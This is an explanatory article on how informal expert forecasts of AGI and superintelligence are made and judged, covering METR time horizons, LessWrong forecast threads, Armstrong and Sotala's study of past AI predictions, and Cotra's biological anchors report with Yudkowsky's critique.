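# Informal Expert Forecasts of Superintelligence: How They Are Made, Disputed and Judged Online

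## What an informal timeline forecast is and how one is made

In AI research and AI safety, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It can be a single year, a probability by a given year, or a probability distribution over future years. The most disputed level is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower level, roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Survey teams and prediction markets also produce timelines, but much of the public argument is about informal ones, which are dates and probabilities that individuals state in open discussion and base mainly on their own judgement.

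Many of the long written arguments appear on LessWrong, a forum with a long interest in AI risk, and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Bloggers publish others on Substack, a newsletter host, and shorter versions circulate on X. Podcasts are another regular source. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), whose podcast guests often argue over dates, wrote that some of them put AGI 20 years away and others 2.

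A survey puts one question, with fixed wording, to a defined group of people. A prediction market pays out under a written rule, called its resolution criteria, and a forecasting tournament adds a score. Informal forecasters work without any of this. They choose the event, the wording and when to speak, and can revise their forecasts at will. In return, readers get the reasoning, often at length, which a survey form rarely has room for. The formal methods also don't have much of a track record on this question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the RAND Corporation, list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

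### Milestone, number, condition, reasoning

In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project and was lead author of its scenario *AI 2027*, wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reprinted the line for a general audience. It gives a year but no probability, and "intelligence explosion" (AI speeding up its own improvement) has no agreed starting point. The forecast behind the line was much more exact and came with a long post of reasoning. According to the project's summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, every one of its forecasters thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of a stronger milestone, TED-AI,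 before 2028.

The milestones need care, because the names sound more alike than the things are.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
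| AGI, as Sarma and colleagues use it | AI can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains |

AC, SAR and TED-AI are the AI Futures Project's terms. An SAR only has to do AI research, so a system could be useless at contract law and still count. AGI, as the table defines it, requires breadth but only at human level, while TED-AI requires breadth at the level of the best experts. Someone could therefore, without contradiction, forecast SAR in 2028, TED-AI in 2029 and superintelligence in 2030, and put AGI before or after all three, depending on whether "economically valuable work" includes physical jobs such as plumbing.

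Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116. Framing the same definition differently shifted answers by another ten to fifteen years. Informal usage is even looser, as when Zvi writes of "superintelligence" in 2027 and uses the word for anything from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) upwards. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning, among other things, AI with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel laureates in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this as an AGI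 forecast and has to work out what would count as meeting it.

It is easy to drop a forecast's conditions when repeating it, and the probability is different without them. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and a 10 per cent chance if somebody does. She thinks a slowdown has a one-in-four chance, so her unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10, or 47.5 per cent. Anyone who repeats the 60 per cent figure without its condition makes her seem to think arrival in 2027 is more likely than not, when overall she thinks it is slightly less likely than not. Both figures reflect the same opinion of the technology. If the slowdown happens, the 60 per cent figure also becomes untestable, because it applied only if nobody slowed down.

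### Median, mode and mean

A forecaster who has a probability distribution over dates but announces only one usually gives the median or the mode. The median is the date by which they think there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence will have arrived, and the mode is the single most likely date. The two are the same if the distribution is symmetric, but timelines rarely are, because superintelligence cannot arrive in the past but could take a very long time.

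A common choice for modelling such a wait is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Two numbers, the median m and the spread σ (sigma), determine the whole distribution. The mode is m × exp(−σ²) and the mean is m × exp(σ²/2). Suppose that at the start of 2027 somebody expects a wait with a median of 4 years and a sigma of 0.8. The median date is then the start of 2031. The mode is 4 × exp(−0.64), or about 2.1 years, which gives a date early in 2029. The mean is 4 × exp(0.32), or about 5.5 years, which gives the middle of 2032. The earliest of these three dates is the most eye-catching, but the same forecast gives only about a 21 per cent chance that the event will have happened by then.

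The same curve produces a second effect that looks like a change of mind. Let two years pass with no event and no other news. The forecaster strikes out the part of the curve that lies in the past and rescales the rest, and the median date moves about ten months later, from the start of 2031 to late that year. A forecaster whose dates slip a little every year may be doing nothing worse than this. (Bigger slips need another explanation.)

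### METR's time horizon

Many recent timelines rely on a measurement called the time horizon, made by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs an AI model on the same tasks and records how often the model succeeds. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve, in which the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), with h and β estimated from the data. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is h, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works. Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on the task suite then in use, METR found 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The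 Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Models' time horizons have grown steeply. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By May 2026 the highest figure was 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. It caused alarm on X, which Marcus tried to calm in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives the same model's horizon at 80 per cent success as 4 hours, but disputes that this figure carries over to real work.

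The longest time horizons are also the least certain. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had already moved to a larger suite in January and re-estimated 14 models on it. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even that suite "nearly saturated". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from 20 November, presents new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, the added tasks include some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and some that are more open-ended.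 In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, but the horizon on checkable tasks kept growing exponentially.

Forecasters like the measure because a straight line on a logarithmic chart is easy to extend. But equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

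### Drawing a curve: LessWrong in 2020

In August 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was new and forecasters did not yet have a trend to extend, LessWrong opened a thread for forecasts of when human-level AGI would arrive. Fourteen people drew their forecasts in Elicit, a tool from the research organisation Ought. They split the future into intervals, entered a probability for each, and posted links to the resulting curves.

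Their methods had little in common. One participant started from the age of the field and the rule of thumb that something has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. AI research began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so the rule gave a median of 64 more years, with a 25% chance of less than 21 years and a 25% chance of more than 192. The participant then mixed in a shorter estimate for the case where current machine learning simply scales up. Ethan Perez named three stages that existing methods would have to get through to reach AGI, gave them chances of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and multiplied these to get 1/4. Another participant, who worked on very large language models, held that ordinary computers could never support an AGI free of "silly" mistakes, and saw a chance of one only in the mid-2030s, if quantum computing succeeded. This participant would have roughly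 agreed with Perez under a definition of AGI that allowed such mistakes.

Some of these numbers were tentative. Ben Pace posted what he called a quick forecast, which gave a 30 per cent chance that humanity would reach a stable state in which nobody can build AGI on their own. A commenter called this far too optimistic. Pace reconsidered, found that he had also filled in one interval by mistake, and cut the figure to 15 per cent, which now included the collapse of civilisation. In the same revision, he raised his figure for current work leading directly to AGI from 10 per cent to 20.

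An inside view is what a forecaster's own reasoning implies, which in Perez's case was the three stages and their product. An all-things-considered view is what the forecaster believes after also weighing other people's opinions. Perez wrote afterwards that he would have moved further if the tool had made it easy to average his curve with that of another user, datscilly. Someone at Ought calculated the average, giving 25 per cent weight to Perez's inside view, 60 per cent to datscilly's curve and 15 per cent to AGI after 2100 or never. This moved the median from 2046 to 2040 without any new facts about AI. The all-things-considered view is the forecaster's best guess, but a reader counting independent opinions needs inside views, because all-things-considered views partly include one another. Perez suggested that people post both, which few forecasters do even now.

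Ought also combined all the curves, weighting each by the votes its comment had received, and got a median of June 2047. That date is hard to interpret because the thread let each participant define "human-level AGI", and the votes measured which comments readers liked. Ought's organiser thought the loose question had worked surprisingly well, since it brought out how differently people read the term. One commenter answered that the numbers meant little when AGI could be anything from a bundle of services that replaces most menial jobs to a system that does everything any human can. The loose question suits a discussion meant to locate disagreements, but the commenter's objection holds for an average of the forecasts.

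### Updating on a trend: Greenblatt in 2025

By 2025 forecasters could tie such judgements to METR's data. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did so that August, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, when he forecast the full automation of AI research and development. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) records what he had expected, what he saw and how much he changed his forecast.

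Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Companies were scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and he thought that with very fast progress the 50 per cent horizon might have reached 8 hours by August. GPT-5 fell well short of that. Progress had still sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. But a single jump with an earlier OpenAI model, o3, might explain the difference. Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25 per cent to about 15 per cent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 per cent to 45 per cent.

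The near date fell furthest because several steps had to come before it. Greenblatt expected the length of task that AI could complete to double every 170 days. About five doublings from GPT-5's level gives 80 hours, or two working weeks, around the start of 2028. He thought AI might begin to speed up research substantially once it reached 80 per cent success on month-long tasks, which would take four years at the same rate. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a chance of roughly 25 per cent. He then allowed a median of about two years to go from month-long benchmark tasks to automated research engineering, and between three months and a year and a half more to automate all of AI research. These last two intervals do a lot to make 2029 unlikely, but they were his own estimates and no benchmark covered them. Only the doubling times came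 from measurement.

Laying out the steps made it possible to say where Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagreed. They differed on whether doublings would come much faster than every 170 days, well before AI could do month-long tasks, because each increase in task length is easier to learn than the last. Kokotajlo put the probability of this at about 35 per cent and Greenblatt at 10 or 15. They also disagreed about the size of the gap between benchmark tasks and automated engineering. A reader of the post objected that Greenblatt was relying too heavily on one release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That objection has some force against the GPT-5 part of the update, but less against the doubling times, which drew on several companies' models.

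The 170-day guess soon looked too slow. Starting from 3 hours in August 2025, it implies about 6 hours in February 2026, when METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12, with a wide interval that barely includes 6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. She could judge this ten months before the deadline because her forecast used a defined unit and a fixed date. Greenblatt's 15 and 45 per cent forecasts also have deadlines, in 2029 and 2033, but anyone judging them will first have to decide what counts as full automation.

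## Armstrong and Sotala's study of past AI predictions

Unlike Cotra's forecast, older predictions of human-level AI rarely included more than a date. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the first systematic attempt to judge them. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012, reprinted in a 2015 volume), they concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts, and that people tend to expect AI in about 20 years, whenever they are writing. The claim about experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error, and although the 20-year claim has held up better, it proves less than people often suppose.

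### Turning statements into years

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Only 95 included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year, his "median human-level AI estimate". If the predictor had given a year a 50 per cent chance, he kept that year. For a range he took the midpoint, rounded down, and for a poll he took the median expert's answer. Some people had predicted a date only for superintelligence, or only for AI below human level. He used those dates without adjusting them, reasoning that both kinds were few and about equally common.

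Phrases like "within thirty years" needed a judgement call because they can describe a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later re-analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, gives an example. People who expect AI "in about 100 years" and people who expect it "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule can put their predictions 50 years apart.

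Recording a forecast as a single year also omits any conditions attached to it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes an early guess by the mathematician I. J. Good that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. Good added that this held if it happened within 100 years, which he thought "odds on". If "odds on" meant 60 per cent, and 20 years was his median if it happened within 100 years, he saw a 30 per cent chance of an artificial brain within 20 years. Recording his forecast as "20 years" and reading that as a median would raise the chance to 50 per cent.

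### Clusters, lifetimes and a misread column

The 95 dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a companion paper by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), put the standard deviation at 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding the few dates after 2100. Many of the dates must therefore be badly wrong, regardless of which prove right.

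The best-known result is that predictions of AI's arrival cluster at 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions coded as expert, 21 (34 per cent) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 coded as non-expert (39 per cent). The other 61 of the 95 predictions fell outside it. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence of a preference for that range.

They also tested the Maes-Garreau law. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, had proposed it in 2007, suggesting that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of it. The law also implies that older people should predict clearly shorter waits, but AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a predictor's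 age and the predicted wait.

The paper's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Eight of its columns recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, and one of these was "expert authority". That column had a mark for 62 predictions and none for the other 33, which matched the paper's numbers of experts and non-experts. The mark seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. An AI researcher who used an explicit model would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks, Jürgen Schmidhuber and I. J. Good were each counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had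 made the error.

Armstrong then redid the count using a division into four groups:

| Group | Wait of 10 to 25 years | Wait of more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

In the corrected data, the groups do differ. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. But these medians come from only 13 and 16 predictions, and there were only six each from futurists and from others. We also can't tell from the difference which group has better judgement, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. It therefore remains unclear whether experts have any special knowledge of when AGI will arrive.

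### When expert judgement can be trusted

Armstrong and Sotala had another reason for doubting the experts, and it does not depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists had spent decades studying which experts deserve trust, and found that the answer depends mostly on the task. The paper reproduces a list based on work by James Shanteau and by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
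|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree on it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get none |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
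| The problem splits into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Feedback is the item on the list that matters most for AI timelines. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether it fell, and after a few hundred forecasts can recognise a 70 per cent chance. Somebody who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades for a result, and will get only one. The only item that clearly favours AI timelines is that everybody expects errors.

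A forecaster can move partway towards the left-hand column by splitting up the problem, building an explicit model, or making interim predictions that can be checked sooner. Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly few had done so. They listed a forecast from an unpublished manuscript by Armstrong among those based only on the predictor's feelings.

Splitting up the problem helps most where the parts need only work and money, which Armstrong and Sotala call "grind". Managers can often estimate how long a project will take, at least if they are not working on it themselves. But nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because that needs an insight. Many of the old predictions extrapolated the growth of computing power and assumed AI would arrive when it reached the level of the brain. They treated AI as pure grind, usually without arguing that no insight was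 missing. Greenblatt's 2025 forecast does better on this list, since he can check his doubling time against METR's measurements every few months, though he can't check his later steps this way.

The companion paper shows how hard it is to pick good forecasters by their credentials. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop included Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They knew what computers could do and proposed a carefully divided programme of research, but they expected ten people to make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade. He was largely right, although he also suggested that digital computers were near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues concede that an observer at the time would have had good reason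 to believe the Dartmouth organisers instead.

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009, which gave Armstrong and colleagues a rare chance to grade a forecaster. They split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments. The volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true, which the paper calls impressive given how specific the statements were. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct. The paper recommends trusting his model more than his judgement, because his trend lines did well but his self-assessment was poor.

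One forecaster's record on consumer technology is only weak evidence about a date for AGI. When Armstrong presented the database on LessWrong, in *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?*, a commenter asked how well people had predicted milestones already reached, such as chess and *Jeopardy!*. The commenter also asked what the AGI dates would look like if each were weighted by its forecaster's accuracy on those milestones. This would supply some of the missing feedback, provided that skill at predicting such milestones carries over to predicting AGI.

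### Which predictions get recorded

A database of published statements is a biased sample of opinion. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a collector will record their predictions. The others will probably leave AI out, so the database won't include their views.

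Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Similarly, the original MIRI collection included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's, although both men had committed to a view about the same date.

AI Impacts cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey summaries entered as single predictions, repeated predictions by the same person less than ten years apart, and entries collected in a biased way. It also added a few missing predictions. These changes reduced the dataset from 95 predictions to 65, but the median year under Armstrong's coding stayed at 2030. To estimate how much selection bias remained, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, since surveys include answers whether or not they are exciting. The survey medians were later by less than a decade, which is too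 little to explain the whole pattern but substantial relative to a predicted wait of 20 years.

A subtler selection problem affects the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed by 2012. The waits they predicted until AI were much like those in the whole database, and Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer predictions probably shared the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this does not follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, three 10-year predictions, two 20-year predictions and one 30-year prediction have failed. The average wait for those six is just under 17 years, compared with 20 for all twelve. So even if forecasting habits never change, failed predictions should have a shorter average wait than the full set, because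 fewer of the long ones have had time to fail.

If the two look alike, as they did in the MIRI data, newer predictions have probably changed. But when AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, it found similar waits. That similarity counts a little against the newer predictions if the older methods were bad. Neither result is firm, because there are only 15 failed predictions.

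### Is AI always 30 years away?

The joke that AI is always some fixed number of decades away is much older than the database. Forum users call it Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, and usually give the number as 30 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky later used it against a far more elaborate forecast. The study gave the joke some academic standing. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites the companion paper and states that predictions cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks.

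The evidence for most of the history of AI is thin. The database has only six predictions from before 1980. All six predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, so the earliest predictors seem to have been more optimistic than later ones. A poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took in 1972 suggests the opposite. Müller and Bostrom reprint its results as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they appear to be head counts. One person expected adult human-level intelligence in 10 years, 17 people in 20 years, 19 in 50, and 25 in more than 50. The last group was the largest, and it was right, because no computer had reached that level by 2022.

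Even if the predicted wait had stayed constant, that would not show that any particular forecast was wrong. Someone who gives AI a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any year, if it has not arrived already, has a median wait of ln 2 / −ln(1 − 0.034), or about 20 years. If AI has still not arrived 20 years later and the yearly chance is unchanged, the median is still 20 years away. Over two years, this forecaster's median date slips by two years, compared with ten months for the lognormal forecaster in the previous section, and neither has made a mistake. If AI arrives in 2040, the people who said "20 years" in 2020 were right. A constant wait does suggest that forecasters are learning little from events, though they should have learned something over several decades of research. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds weak evidence that people tend to predict AI in about 20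 years, and little evidence that this tendency is a bias.

Predicted waits have since become much shorter. Ought's combined curve from 2020 had a median 27 years ahead, close to the 30 years that Platt's law requires. Greenblatt later gave a 45 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2033, a little over seven years after the forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and that forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have fallen from 50 years away to five. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher the following year. These forecasts concern different milestones, and the shortest ones have always received the most attention, but a forecast made in 2026 would have to give a date of 2056 to fit Platt's law.

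The new dates break the pattern, but that does not make them right. The Dartmouth organisers were too optimistic when they expected significant progress in a single summer. Still, a one-year or four-year forecast is better in one respect, because it can be checked while the forecaster is still around to learn from the result.

In the introduction to their 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues cite the companion paper, alongside a 2023 blog post by Jacob Steinhardt, for the statement that forecasting methods are young and disputed, with short track records. This statement does not depend on the faulty comparison of experts and non-experts.

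The older cluster of predictions at "about 20 years" may prove more accurate than its reputation suggests. Most of the predictions in the database date from the decade or two before 2012, and a 20-year forecast made in 2010 is for 2030. If the short forecasts made in 2026 are right, some of the older ones will be too.

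## The biological anchors report and Yudkowsky's objection

Armstrong and Sotala had found that surprisingly few people who predicted AI built an explicit model first. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a very elaborate one. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when somebody would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median was about 2050. She circulated the report as a draft and asked readers not to post its graphs on social media, but it became the best-known timeline of the early 2020s, and several later forecasters got their own dates by changing its inputs.

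### From a brain to a date

The model assumes that computation is a key bottleneck to AI progress, according to a visual summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. In the model, transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when somebody can afford enough computation for the training run it requires. The affordable amount rises as spending grows and chips get cheaper, while the required amount falls as researchers find better algorithms. The unit for both is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication.

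Nobody knows the required amount, so Cotra looked to biology for it. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the human brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra took 10^15 as her central figure and allowed an AI system ten times as much, because the neural networks of 2020 seemed cruder than brains. That is only the cost of running the system. Training costs far more, since the network has to work through an enormous number of examples, and Cotra estimated it with this formula:

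training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the FLOP the system uses per "subjective second", the work that stands in for one second of human thought, and is about 10^16. P is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values), which Cotra put at about 3 × 10^14. K·P^α estimates how many examples a network of that size needs, based on how earlier networks scaled. H is the horizon length, or how many subjective seconds the system must act before it can tell how well it did. H might be one second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and moving it from seconds to years raises the median requirement from about 10^31 FLOP to about 10^38.

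Three of her six anchors use this formula with a short, medium or long horizon. The lifetime anchor equates the training run with the computation a human brain does while growing up. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second for about 10^9 seconds does 10^24 FLOP, though Cotra's adjusted median for this anchor was much higher. The genome anchor assumes the AI has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and it uses a long horizon. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds of animal life by 10^20 animals and 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal, which assumes that the average animal does about as much computation as a nematode worm.

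| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP required in 2020 | Requirement halves every | Most it can ever fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
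| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. For comparison, OpenAI had used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3. Cotra chose the weights by judgement. David Roodman reviewed the work in April 2020 and, according to the EA Forum post *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, objected mainly to its inclusive approach to mixing the anchors.

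Take the medium-horizon anchor as an example. At the 2020 price of $1 per 10^17 FLOP, the training run would have cost 300 quadrillion dollars. The requirement then halves every two years until it reaches its limit of 3 × 10^31 FLOP around 2040. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and twice as much every two years after that. By 2043 the price has halved 9.2 times, so a dollar buys 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP, and spending has doubled nine times, to $512 billion. Multiplying the two gives 3 × 10^31 FLOP, just enough to meet the requirement. (Cotra also capped spending at 1 per cent of GDP, which delays the date by less than a year.)

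Cotra turned such dates into probabilities by spreading each anchor's requirement over several orders of magnitude around its median. In this example, half of the medium-horizon distribution is affordable by 2043. The anchor has a weight of 30 per cent, so it contributes 15 percentage points to the chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year. Adding all the anchors' contributions for each year gives the full curve, which reaches about 10 per cent by 2031, 18 per cent by 2036 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. The median of this forecast is 2053 in Cotra's spreadsheet, 2050 in her rounded figure and 2052 in *Biological Anchors* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022). Cotra also named 2040 and 2090 as the earliest and latest medians she found plausible.

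The curve gives the chance that enough computation is affordable, not the chance that transformative AI exists. Cotra expected it to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when a lack of data or testing might hold developers back, and to understate it late in the century, when someone might well have found another way to build it. She still used the curve as a rough central estimate.

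### The trick that never works

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, thought the whole approach should be thrown out. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), through a long dialogue between himself, earlier forecasters and an imaginary Open Philanthropy.

The earliest of these forecasters, the roboticist Hans Moravec, estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He projected when supercomputers would match it and predicted strong AI by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to when he had projected, but strong AI did not follow. Kurzweil later put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Around 2006, somebody on the internet estimated that evolution had used around 10^43 operations to produce brains, and concluded that AGI was far away. That person thought Moravec's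 only mistake was counting the operations needed to run a brain instead of those needed to design one. Yudkowsky saw Cotra's use of training runs as another correction of this kind that left the underlying mistake in place.

Yudkowsky argued that the resources a brain consumes don't tell us what an AI will consume. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that this comparison is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. We know much less about how either one turns computation into intelligence, and Yudkowsky argued that if we knew more, comparing their computation would look just as absurd.

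Yudkowsky accepted Cotra's rule that AGI arrives when growing computing power meets the falling amount of computation AGI requires. But to find the date, a forecaster needs to know how fast knowledge of AI is growing and how much computation AGI takes at each level of knowledge, and Yudkowsky thought nobody could work out either. Cotra had estimated both, using biology to set the initial requirement and assuming that it halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that researchers also switch to different methods, as they did when deep learning replaced earlier techniques, besides making existing ones more efficient. If better algorithms had only halved the requirement every two or three years, he said, somebody with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation should be able to build a professional-level Go program.

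Yudkowsky also brought up Platt's law, the joke that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away, because the 2020 report's median was 2050. He suspected that the report's adjustable inputs had allowed it to reach a conventional answer.

### What a refutation implies about the date

Near the end of the dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy complains that Yudkowsky has said both that the estimate gives almost no information about the date and that the estimate is too late. He concedes that there is "some justice" in the complaint and separates the two claims. The first is a criticism of the biological method, while his judgment that Cotra's dates are too late comes from his own view of AI.

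The first claim doesn't support the second. If a model carries no information, a reader who relied on it should return to what they would have believed without it. Suppose one reader moved their median from 2040 to 2045 after reading Cotra, while another moved theirs from 2080 to 2065. If Yudkowsky convinces both that the model is worthless, the first should move five years earlier and the second fifteen years later.

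A critic who says the date is too late has to say which input is wrong and in which direction. Yudkowsky offered such a reason when he argued that the computation needed to build AGI by the most efficient known method should keep falling, because knowledge accumulates and rarely disappears. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, had already cut the requirement to about ten orders of magnitude below the amount needed to repeat evolution, and he expected later methods to move it further towards the amount needed to run one brain. But Cotra's requirement also fell over time, so his argument works only if the requirement falls faster than she assumed or starts lower, and either would be a correction to her model.

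Other considerations weighed against an earlier forecast. Yudkowsky himself suspected that the GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, which would have meant a long wait unless a replacement came quickly. Alexander pointed out that Moravec's forecast had been too early, which makes it an odd precedent for calling Cotra's too late.

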